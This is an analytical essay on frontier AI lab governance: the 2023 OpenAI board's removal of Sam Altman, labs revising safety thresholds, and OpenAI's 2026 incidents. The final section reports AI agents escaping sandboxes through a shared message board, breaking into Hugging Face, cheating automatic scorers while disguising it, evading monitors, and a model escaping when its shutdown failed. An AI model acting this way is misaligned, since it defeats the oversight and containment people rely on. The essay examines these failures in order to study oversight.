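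Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's contains a trigger for restricting or removing executives. Both companies promise "appropriate and proportional corrective action" for a substantiated breach, but don't specify what that means for a chief executive. Anthropic comes closest to a trigger by requiring that a complaint about its scaling officer's conduct also go to a board member. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) aims to address severe risks from models' capabilities rather than executives' honesty.

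OpenAI does have a good model for such a trigger in its monitoring of AI agents. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when the monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule specifies an event, a deadline and a reversible default, so nobody has to convince others that a pause is justified before it begins.

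### A sample trigger for executives

Overseers could similarly require an outside investigation if the leadership makes two material misstatements to the safety committee within a year. A misstatement would be any false statement of fact, whether or not the speaker meant to deceive. It would be material if a reasonable committee member would have wanted to know the truth before deciding. Leaving out intent makes the rule easier to apply, because overseers can use test logs to show that a statement was false. The investigation can then look into why someone made it.

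As an invented example, suppose the committee would discover an average of one material misstatement every four years if the leadership is careful, and one every year if the leadership is misleading it. Suppose also that the misstatements occur at random, and that the committee starts with a 10% probability that it is being misled.

| Discovered within a year | Chance if the leadership is careful | Chance if it is misleading | Probability that it is misleading |
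|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 22% | 63% | 24% |
| At least two | 2.6% | 26% | 53% |

When this trigger is met, the probability that the leadership is misleading its overseers is about 50%, compared with the 5% that justified an inquiry in the earlier worked example. Even one misstatement would be enough to justify an inquiry. The rule should therefore say when the committee must investigate, and leave it free to investigate sooner. The rule is mainly useful when directors are reluctant to act, because they might otherwise excuse a fourth misstatement on the grounds that they had excused the first three. It would catch only about a quarter of misleading leaderships each year, because many false statements never come to light.

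Borderline misstatements would cause the most argument. Suppose the chief executive tells the committee that testing is complete when one of twenty required tests is still running, and two days later that test finds nothing. The executive will say the false statement made no difference. The committee should judge materiality by what it knew when it heard the statement, because the later clean result was luck. It could also list subjects on which any false statement counts as material, such as which tests the lab ran and which it skipped. An outside lawyer could settle the remaining disputes within two weeks, and if the lawyer hasn't ruled by then, the statement would count as material. Exempting errors that executives correct unprompted within two days would encourage them to do so.

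If only written statements count, executives might also write less down and give their assurances by telephone. To prevent this, the committee could require a signed statement every quarter on the listed subjects, keep its own minutes of executives' answers to direct questions, and count a refusal to answer as a misstatement. But executives who fear the trigger will have lawyers draft their answers and will speculate less about what worries them. The committee would probably learn more if it exempted forecasts and opinions from the trigger and took the test logs directly from the lab's systems.

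The trigger doesn't work against a danger that nobody thought to ask about. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. An executive could have made the same mistake without saying anything false. The overseers therefore need a general power alongside the trigger, such as letting any two independent directors open an inquiry by giving a written reason. The heart trial's board needed similar freedom because doctors had expected the drugs to save lives.

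### Whether labs move their thresholds

A rule agreed in advance is of little use if the people it binds can loosen it when it starts to constrain them. Critics accuse labs of doing this, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would handle the problem through its usage policies instead.

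In May 2025 Anthropic changed its next security standard so that it had to protect models against theft by a smaller group of insiders. Eight days later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it made the change because users were more likely to misuse the model by getting around its safeguards than by stealing it, and because few employees would be capable of theft. That reasoning is plausible, but critics could easily object that Anthropic loosened the standard just before applying it.

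A much larger change came in February 2026. The earlier policy included a commitment to pause development if safeguards fell short, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced it with the narrower promises about delay, arguing that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". One critic, commenting on the post on LessWrong, replied that the old text had read as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments.

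Karnofsky also wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which makes it less likely that one worrying test result prompted it. But it means that for much of that year, outsiders were relying on a commitment that an influential insider wanted to drop.

Anthropic has since revised its threshold for automated research twice, in April and July 2026. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, and a steady trend might continue. It published an explanation with each change, so outsiders can at least dispute the changes.

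OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a harder case for the critics because OpenAI didn't redefine the threshold to let the model through. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later it said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level, and it released the model two days later.

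The decision depended on OpenAI's own judgment that its safeguards were good enough. In tests of whether it could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, and OpenAI had further safeguards in case the model did not refuse. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, but the update was still unfinished when one did. The company had therefore set a demanding threshold years ahead but left the standard for passing it until the last few weeks.

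Revising a threshold as models approach it is only weak evidence of bad faith. Engineers learn most about a capability when a model is close to having it, so honest labs would often revise their rules then too. Some revisions make the rules stricter, as Google DeepMind's lower tier does. Overseers can learn more by checking whether the next model crosses the old threshold but not the new one.

### How firmly to commit

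The best argument for discretion is that nobody can write good rules for technology that changes this fast. A rigid rule could force a board to investigate trivial errors or hold back a model over an obsolete test. Even trial boards treat their statistical boundaries as guidance, and may continue a trial that crosses one if the rest of the data point the other way.

But discretion is least reliable when overseers most need it, because directors facing an impressive chief executive and an expensive launch can always find a reason to wait. A rule adopted two years earlier also makes their response less personal, since the executive can't easily claim that the directors invented the standard to settle a quarrel.

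Overseers can commit in advance to their mildest responses, such as opening an inquiry or holding a release for a few days. For suspension or removal, a trigger should only require them to meet and vote, since two false statements could come from a liar or from a badly run testing team. They should also have to record their reasons if they decide to do nothing.

Labs should be much stricter about changing the rules. In a well-run trial, people who have seen the interim results don't rewrite the stopping rule, because they know which version would stop the trial. Labs can't copy this exactly, since the people who understand a threshold usually know how the next model is scoring. But a board could let stricter rules take effect at once and apply looser ones only to models whose training starts after the change. Any loosening of the trigger on misstatements could also require a year's wait and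 the votes of directors who don't work for the company.

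## OpenAI's board and Sam Altman in 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but the dismissal lasted four days. The directors had not published beforehand what would lead them to dismiss him, and they offered almost no evidence for the decision afterwards.

Much of the directors' evidence has since become public, mainly through a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* investigation and sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A fair judgment of their decision depends only on what they knew that Friday.

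### What the directors had seen for themselves

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University think tank.

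One of the directors' oldest complaints was that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, said the whole board had been extremely concerned. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her account matches Toner's. Hardly anyone expected much from the launch, so Altman's silence is weak evidence of dishonesty, but better evidence that the board couldn't rely on hearing about important decisions.

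Two other complaints involved the joint safety board, a panel that was supposed to review OpenAI's models before release. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, which summarises the *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that Altman said the panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found it had approved only one. Altman also reportedly let Microsoft test GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval and didn't tell the directors. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India test among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

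The directors had also learned that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. The complaint was that he had kept quiet about the fund, not that he had lied. Toner has said the ownership mattered because Altman had claimed to be an independent board member. Altman said the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons.

The most serious allegation was that Altman misquoted one director to another in order to change the board that oversaw him. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic. Altman was entitled to want her off the board. Sutskever found the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point supported asking her to leave. But Altman allegedly told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave, and McCauley said she had never said so. Mowshowitz thinks this alone required the board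 to fire him.

It was also some of the directors' best evidence, because Sutskever had heard Altman's statement and McCauley knew what she had said. But the directors voted without giving Altman a chance to explain. He might have only exaggerated a lukewarm remark of McCauley's.

Altman rejects this account entirely. At the trial, he refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying and insisted that the cause was miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

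### Sutskever's 52 pages

In autumn 2023, Sutskever told the independent directors about his own concerns, and one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He sent it to the three independent directors in a disappearing email, along with a similar memo about Brockman. He thought they should dismiss Altman. These details come from the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which records his sworn testimony from October 2025.

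Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In one episode, Altman allegedly told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need to go through the joint safety board, but Jason Kwon, the head lawyer, denied saying this. Murati has since testified that she compared the two men's accounts, found that they didn't match, and had the model reviewed as a precaution. Her evidence was therefore fairly good, but Sutskever's was much weaker because he never spoke to Kwon. Under oath, he said he didn't know whether the model had gone through review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

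Other claims had passed through more people. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever didn't check with Lightcap. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, later said that Altman had not been fired, but had been asked to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI.

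Sutskever had some direct knowledge. He said Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. That could be dishonesty, but a manager who hates disappointing people might do the same.

| Allegation | Who knew at first hand | An obvious check before voting |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misquoted McCauley about Toner's seat | Sutskever, McCauley, Altman | Ask Altman what he had said and why |
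| He overstated the GPT-4 approvals | Toner, from her own check | Ask Altman for the approvals he had in mind |
| He misquoted the lawyers about GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, Kwon, Altman | Ask Kwon |
| He made conflicting promises about research | Sutskever, Pachocki, Altman | Ask Pachocki |
| He retaliated against Murati for criticising him | Murati, Altman, and Diane Yoon, who sat in on their meetings | Ask Yoon |
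| Y Combinator pushed him out | Its partners and Altman | Ask Graham |

Sutskever contacted none of the potential witnesses his questioner asked about, because it "didn't occur" to him. In the memo he suggested that the directors talk to two other colleagues, but he doesn't know whether they did. Most of what he sent the directors was secondhand, and he now thinks secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

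The 52-page memo was weaker evidence than its length suggested, but the directors had other evidence that strengthened their case. Toner has said that they discussed removing Altman for over a month, and that two executives described a toxic atmosphere to them and didn't expect him to change. Neither Toner's check of the approvals nor McCauley's denial depended on Murati. The directors could reasonably have concluded that Altman had probably misled some of them. They had much less reason to think he had released anything dangerous.

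### The vote and the announcement

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but he thought it hopeless until most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". After three of the board's nine members left without being replaced, Sutskever and the three independent directors had four of the six votes.

Board members dismissed Altman on a video call that did not include Brockman, the board's chair. Brockman lost his seat the same day and then quit the company. MacLellan (2023) reported in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* that the investors were surprised too, including Microsoft, which had put in $13 billion.

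The board announced (OpenAI, 2023) that, after a "deliberative review process", it had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job. They gave no example. They made Murati interim chief executive but, according to Mowshowitz, didn't tell even her why they had fired Altman. Mowshowitz thinks they stayed quiet largely to protect her as their source.

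That weekend, employees received the first details about the dismissal. The company said it had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and blamed a breakdown in communications between Altman and the board.

Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Sutskever recalls Toner answering that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. In principle she was right, since a charity meant to benefit humanity might do better to close than to build something dangerous. But she needed evidence that Altman's leadership was dangerous enough to justify closing OpenAI, and the directors had shown the staff none.

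### The reversal

Employees threatened to quit unless the board gave Altman his job back. Within three days, more than 700 of about 800 employees had signed their letter, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI unit. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that Microsoft had asked the board for clarity while preparing to hire other OpenAI staff if necessary, and denied demanding Altman's return (Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

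The signatures on the employees' letter are poor evidence about Altman's honesty, because the people who signed had not seen the allegations. Microsoft's offer also made threatening to leave much less risky, and many employees stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. Toner has also said that staff feared retaliation if Altman returned and they had not signed. But the letter was strong evidence that the dismissal would not last.

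Sutskever signed it too, and he later said he had changed sides to save the company. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He was also unhappy about a proposal that weekend to merge OpenAI with Anthropic and put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He didn't know which side had suggested it, but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" than he was. The talks ended quickly.

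Altman testified that, the morning after the board fired him, it asked him to come back. He agreed to return only if the old board left. Under the deal reached on 21 November, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats and D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined as the third director. Altman and Taylor announced a non-voting seat for Microsoft in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

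### What WilmerHale found, and what OpenAI published

Taylor and Summers oversaw a review of the dismissal. On 8 December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Three months later, OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long.

In the summary, the lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, and said it did not result from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. They found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" but in a hurry, and did not warn key stakeholders, make a full inquiry or let Altman respond. The directors had not expected to destabilise the company. The lawyers also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

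The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal does not show that the board was unreasonable to dismiss him. Conduct mandates removal only if no reasonable board could keep the person, and reasonable boards would disagree about whether to keep many executives. The lawyers also said that the board's announcement had accurately described its reasons, which means the directors believed Altman had not been candid with them, but not that they were right.

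OpenAI published no finding on any particular allegation, so readers can't tell whether Altman misquoted McCauley or misstated the approvals. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, noted that the summary didn't explain where the loss of trust came from. WilmerHale's lawyers may have found no lies, found lies but judged that they didn't require removal, or found the evidence too mixed to decide. Zilis testified that the failure to tell the public what had really happened worried her more than anything else about the episode.

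The statement about product safety should also be read carefully, because two of the complaints involved safety approvals. The directors were probably worried more about whether Altman was telling them the truth than about whether those versions of GPT-4 were dangerous. But if a board can't trust its chief executive's reports, it can't rely on them about safety either. Taylor still cited the finding when he replied to the account Toner gave in a podcast in 2024, and he didn't dispute her specific claims in that reply.

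Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent. Their position was still awkward, because they had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back and a finding against him could have restarted the crisis. Publishing WilmerHale's conclusion on each allegation would have largely addressed that concern.

### The testimony in Musk's lawsuit

In April and May 2026, a federal court in Oakland heard Musk's claim that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. Musk wanted Altman off the board, so his lawyers had a strong reason to present testimony from the directors who had removed him in 2023.

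*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner attributed the dismissal to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to any single cause. McCauley testified that the directors had "buckets of concerns" and seriously doubted that they could trust what Altman told them, The Mendocino Voice reported. She said they had also heard that others at OpenAI were copying his dishonesty. Sutskever stood by his memo and said he had spent about a year gathering evidence (*Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, The Star, 2026).

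Altman told the jury he was honest and trustworthy. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he typically did but had told the occasional lie, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). He also doubted that a lack of candour was the board's full reason for firing him.

All of them had something at stake. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had led to them losing their board seats, and Altman was defending his job. Sutskever has his own AI company, but he also holds a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion, and he thinks OpenAI is probably paying his lawyers. His criticism of Altman is somewhat more believable because it went against his financial interest.

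Murati now runs a competing company, but she is probably the most informative witness, because she fully supported neither side. She said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was sometimes deceptive. She supplied much of the evidence against him and believed it, but she wanted him to stay and didn't think it justified what the board was doing. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared the company would collapse. She also thought they had not followed a process that people could trust.

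David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, came closest to stating a standard. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board can't accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. That seems right, but Murati testified that the model did go through review, which contradicts half of the assumption.

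On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether Altman had lied to the board or whether it should have removed him.

Some later evidence makes the directors' suspicion look more plausible. In 2024 it became public that OpenAI had demanded non-disparagement promises from departing staff, and Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to their equity. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, declared in a 2025 court filing that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew (Fortune (2025)). If Markov is right, Altman's conduct resembled what the directors alleged. But the directors didn't have Markov's declaration in November 2023, so it can't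 show that they had enough evidence to act.

### Whether a milder step would have worked

The directors had reasons to move quickly and in secret. Sutskever kept his memo from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions "disappear". Toner has said that Altman would have fought the board as soon as he suspected its plan, so the directors could tell almost nobody except their lawyers. They already believed he had tried to push Toner out by misquoting a colleague. McCauley testified that, after the dismissal, they heard he and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The directors' majority was also fragile, and Sutskever changed sides within days.

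Critics at the time thought the process was a mess. Evan Epstein, a governance scholar whom MacLellan interviewed, was astonished that neither the chair nor the main investors knew. Sutskever now calls the process "rushed" and blames the board's inexperience. The directors had discussed the matter in secret for over a month, long enough to check several of the claims or at least write down their reasons. No account so far has identified a dangerous release that they had to stop that week.

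An inquiry would have been worth the delay, because its findings could have changed the decision. An outside lawyer could have interviewed Kwon, Pachocki and Yoon in a few days, and asked Altman about the approvals and the conversation with Sutskever. Altman would have heard about the inquiry almost at once, but the directors already had the screenshots, and he couldn't outvote them while all four stuck together. His best chance would have been to win back Sutskever, who had recently supported asking Toner to leave. That was a real danger, but if two weeks of questions could split the majority, a staff revolt would probably have split it anyway.

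Filling the board's three empty seats would have looked routine and helped with its inexperience. A director who had dismissed a chief executive before might have predicted how employees and Microsoft would react. But the search would have taken weeks, and Altman and Brockman would have pushed their own candidates. New directors also wouldn't have known any more than the existing ones about what the safety panel had approved. To find that out, the board needed its own access to the panel's records.

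**A formal warning** suited the complaints about approvals and the startup fund. The directors could have listed the statements they doubted, asked Altman for written answers within a week, and told him they would fire him if he made another false statement. His answers might have cleared him of some charges, and any false answer would have given the board written evidence it could show to anyone. A warning was a poor response to the charge about Toner's seat, because if Altman had manipulated the board to remove a critic, he could have used the extra time to try again.

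A suspension would have kept Altman away from the company for a few weeks while outside lawyers interviewed people who normally reported to him. His alleged retaliation against Murati was a decent reason not to leave him in charge of the witnesses. The board could truthfully have said that it had received serious allegations and had not yet decided whether they were true. Some employees would still have revolted, and Altman could still have gone to Microsoft. But it is harder to threaten mass resignation over three weeks of paid leave when the board has promised a decision at the end. Murati, who objected to the board's process, might also have defended one she could explain to her colleagues.

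The board's best course was probably to check the main claims quietly for a few days, brief Murati and Microsoft, and then suspend Altman and announce an outside inquiry, though nobody can show that this would have worked. Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that if the reported facts are true, any responsible board would have voted to remove Altman, and that the directors' real failure was that they didn't explain their decision. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor MacLellan interviewed, similarly thought the board might have made the right decision but undermined it by carrying it out badly.

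That view is plausible for the charge about Toner's seat, if the charge is true. But the lack of explanation was partly due to the lack of inquiry, because the directors would have found it hard to publish a persuasive account of claims they had not checked and Altman had not answered.

### Evidence that convinces directors and evidence that convinces staff

Toner has said that Altman could explain away any single incident, but that the accumulation made him impossible to trust. A director who has lived through ten such incidents may be right to distrust him. An employee who hears about them afterwards will probably look for an innocent explanation of each one, and may judge the whole case by its weakest example. Evidence can therefore convince directors who know the witnesses without being good enough for the staff and investors whose cooperation the board needs.

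This affects whether a removal is worth attempting. The earlier example assumed that the removal would last, with a gain of 60 units if the charge was true and a loss of 40 if it was false. Suppose instead that the removal can fail, and that failure means a loss of 20 units even if the charge is true, because the executive returns and their critics on the board leave. If q is the chance that the removal lasts, the expected gain from removing a guilty executive is 60q − 20(1 − q), or 80q − 20.

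| Chance that the removal lasts | Expected gain if the charge is true | Removal beats doing nothing when the charge is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 40% |
| 75% | 40 | 50% |
| 50% | 20 | 67% |
| 25% | 0 | Never |

Removal is a bad choice when it has only a one in four chance of lasting, even for directors who are certain. OpenAI's directors seem to have assumed that their chances were near the top of the table, since WilmerHale found that they didn't expect to destabilise the company. After they refused to explain themselves, their chances were probably near the bottom.

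The directors could have said more without exposing Murati. Toner had checked the GPT-4 safety approvals herself, and McCauley could have said publicly that Altman had misquoted her. If the directors had put those two allegations to Altman and then published them with his reply, employees would have had specific claims to judge. Some would have dismissed the second as a squabble over a board seat. The allegation that he had made a false statement about safety approvals would have been harder to dismiss, because the lab's safety mission had drawn many of them to work there.

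However, a board shouldn't need publicly sufficient evidence for every override. That requirement would most protect the most popular executives, and staff loyalty is weak evidence that an executive is honest with the board. Some evidence also has to stay secret to protect sources or safeguards. A board should consider whether the staff would accept the evidence when it chooses a response, but not when it decides whether to believe the charge. Directors who are convinced but can't show why can still hold back a release or demand the test logs, since neither step needs the support of hundreds of employees. If they think the executive has to go, they can first have an investigator the staff trust examine the secret evidence and report whether it supports the charge.

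## OpenAI's safety overseers in 2026

In 2023, OpenAI's directors acted on evidence that few people outside the boardroom could see. By autumn 2026, anyone could read about serious safety failures at OpenAI, many of them in the company's own reports. But its overseers, meaning the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, had not publicly overruled management on anything. The table shows whether management or the overseers acted at each step.

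| Date (2026) | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | On-call staff notice AI agents misusing an internal service and let the test continue | Management's staff |
| 5–7 July | Staff repair the service and the tests resume | Management |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI finds that its agents have hacked Hugging Face, stops the tests and tells the public | Management, with the committee overseeing a review |
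| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some training | Management |
| 9 September | Paul Christiano joins the Foundation's board and the committee | Overseers |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training again after another escape | Management |
| By 1 October | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers | Management |
| 8 October | The researchers publish a letter to the committee | No known public reply |
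| 16–18 November | OpenAI announces outside assessors, safety cases and new reviews | Management |

### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. The models worked as agents inside sandboxes, isolated computers that restrict what a model can reach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service, then used the service to reach the internet. In July, agents stuck on a set of hacking exercises looked for the answers online and broke into Hugging Face's servers because they thought the answers might be there.

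OpenAI's staff had several warnings, dated in the company's technical report on the incident. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service. Staff repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day and inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an attack.

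The incident was strong evidence about risk. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorization. But OpenAI had switched off many of its customer safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software it uses for customers. The danger was therefore mainly in internal testing. The committee's clearest power is over releases, but it could probably have demanded stricter controls on testing too.

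A committee judging management's competence should look most closely at the restart on 7 July. By then staff knew that agents had seized control of an internal system. OpenAI says the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although staff responding on 27 June had already identified the board. The leaders seem to have treated the problem as a software flaw to patch rather than as models getting around their limits. OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests. The monitoring software OpenAI had by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

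These events suggest that management had set no clear rules on who could stop a test, since OpenAI promised in August to write them. They don't show that a senior executive was reckless, because on-call staff made the June decision and OpenAI's report doesn't name whoever approved the restart.

The evidence on candour is mixed. OpenAI disclosed its part within two days of detecting the activity. Its first account, OpenAI (2026), didn't mention the warnings of May and June, though the company may not have pieced them together by then. OpenAI described them in late August. In its blog post, it admitted a mistake, writing that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it wrote only that they "could have". A committee could reasonably ask which wording the leadership stands by.

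The July account is also the best public evidence of what the committee did. OpenAI wrote that it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", and that it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls that slowed its research. It also promised to take the finished review to the committee.

### METR's six days

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices assessing how the agents had behaved. One of them reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents tried hard to disguise their cheating but rarely seemed to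 want to deceive people.

The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned remedies. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The researchers took no payment. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it (reposted by beSpacific, 2026).

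Their findings are therefore good evidence about the models but almost none about management. The committee could have asked METR to cover the decisions of 27 June and 7 July as well. It isn't publicly clear whether the committee had any say in the scope.

### The preparedness team and the August pause

On 17 August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the story and included OpenAI's reply that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team". The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

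Both sides accept that senior staff in different teams are responsible for different dangers, and they dispute only whether that amounts to disbanding the team. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the dangers together. This could matter for an incident like July's, which was both a cybersecurity failure and a failure of the models to stay within their instructions. But specialists may do better work inside the teams that build the models. The reorganisation is weak evidence about risk, and it would be evidence against management's competence only if nobody had the job of combining the separate assessments. A committee can settle that by asking who does it. To judge management's candour, directors should consider whether they learned of the change from management or from a newspaper.

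The next day OpenAI announced that it had slowed its development of new models because of the Hugging Face incident and the early signs that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Axios put the pause at two weeks. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

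A pause is better evidence of concern than a promise, because the lab loses time that its competitors can use, but it doesn't show as strongly that management needed no supervision. OpenAI's pause restricted training, but the company still released Astra on 3 September. The public evidence doesn't show how closely the committee examined that decision.

### A new committee member and a second escape

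The overseers' one clear public step came on 9 September, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing frontier models. The Foundation noted that he would recuse himself from model evaluations and OpenAI matters in his government role. On joining, he wrote that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

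The Foundation would have had to appoint someone even if the summer had been quiet, because the deadline for adding another Foundation-only director, set by the 2025 settlement with California, was only weeks away. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the overseers were responding to the summer's events. The choice of Christiano is more informative, because a board that wanted an undemanding colleague would probably not have picked someone with his views. He also gives the committee a member who can read test results for himself.

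Eleven days later, another model escaped containment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the internal research model found a gap in the restrictions on its training environment, and the mechanism for shutting it down failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

The second escape reflects worse on OpenAI's competence than the first, although it seems to have done less damage. In July OpenAI could say that nobody had seen such an escape before. By September it had published a long list of lessons, including better ways to stop a run. Some of the tools for stopping a run were still under development, so the committee would need to review what management had told it before training resumed. If managers had called the shutdown mechanism reliable, they had misinformed the committee, perhaps innocently,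 but if they had admitted that it was unproven, the committee had a chance to object.

OpenAI's late disclosures added to the doubts about its candour. Australia's government said OpenAI had taken 84 days to report a hack of the national health-care system, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the premise that the company was failing to train safe models. By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents, as Nolan reported. California's attorney general had also issued a subpoena by then.

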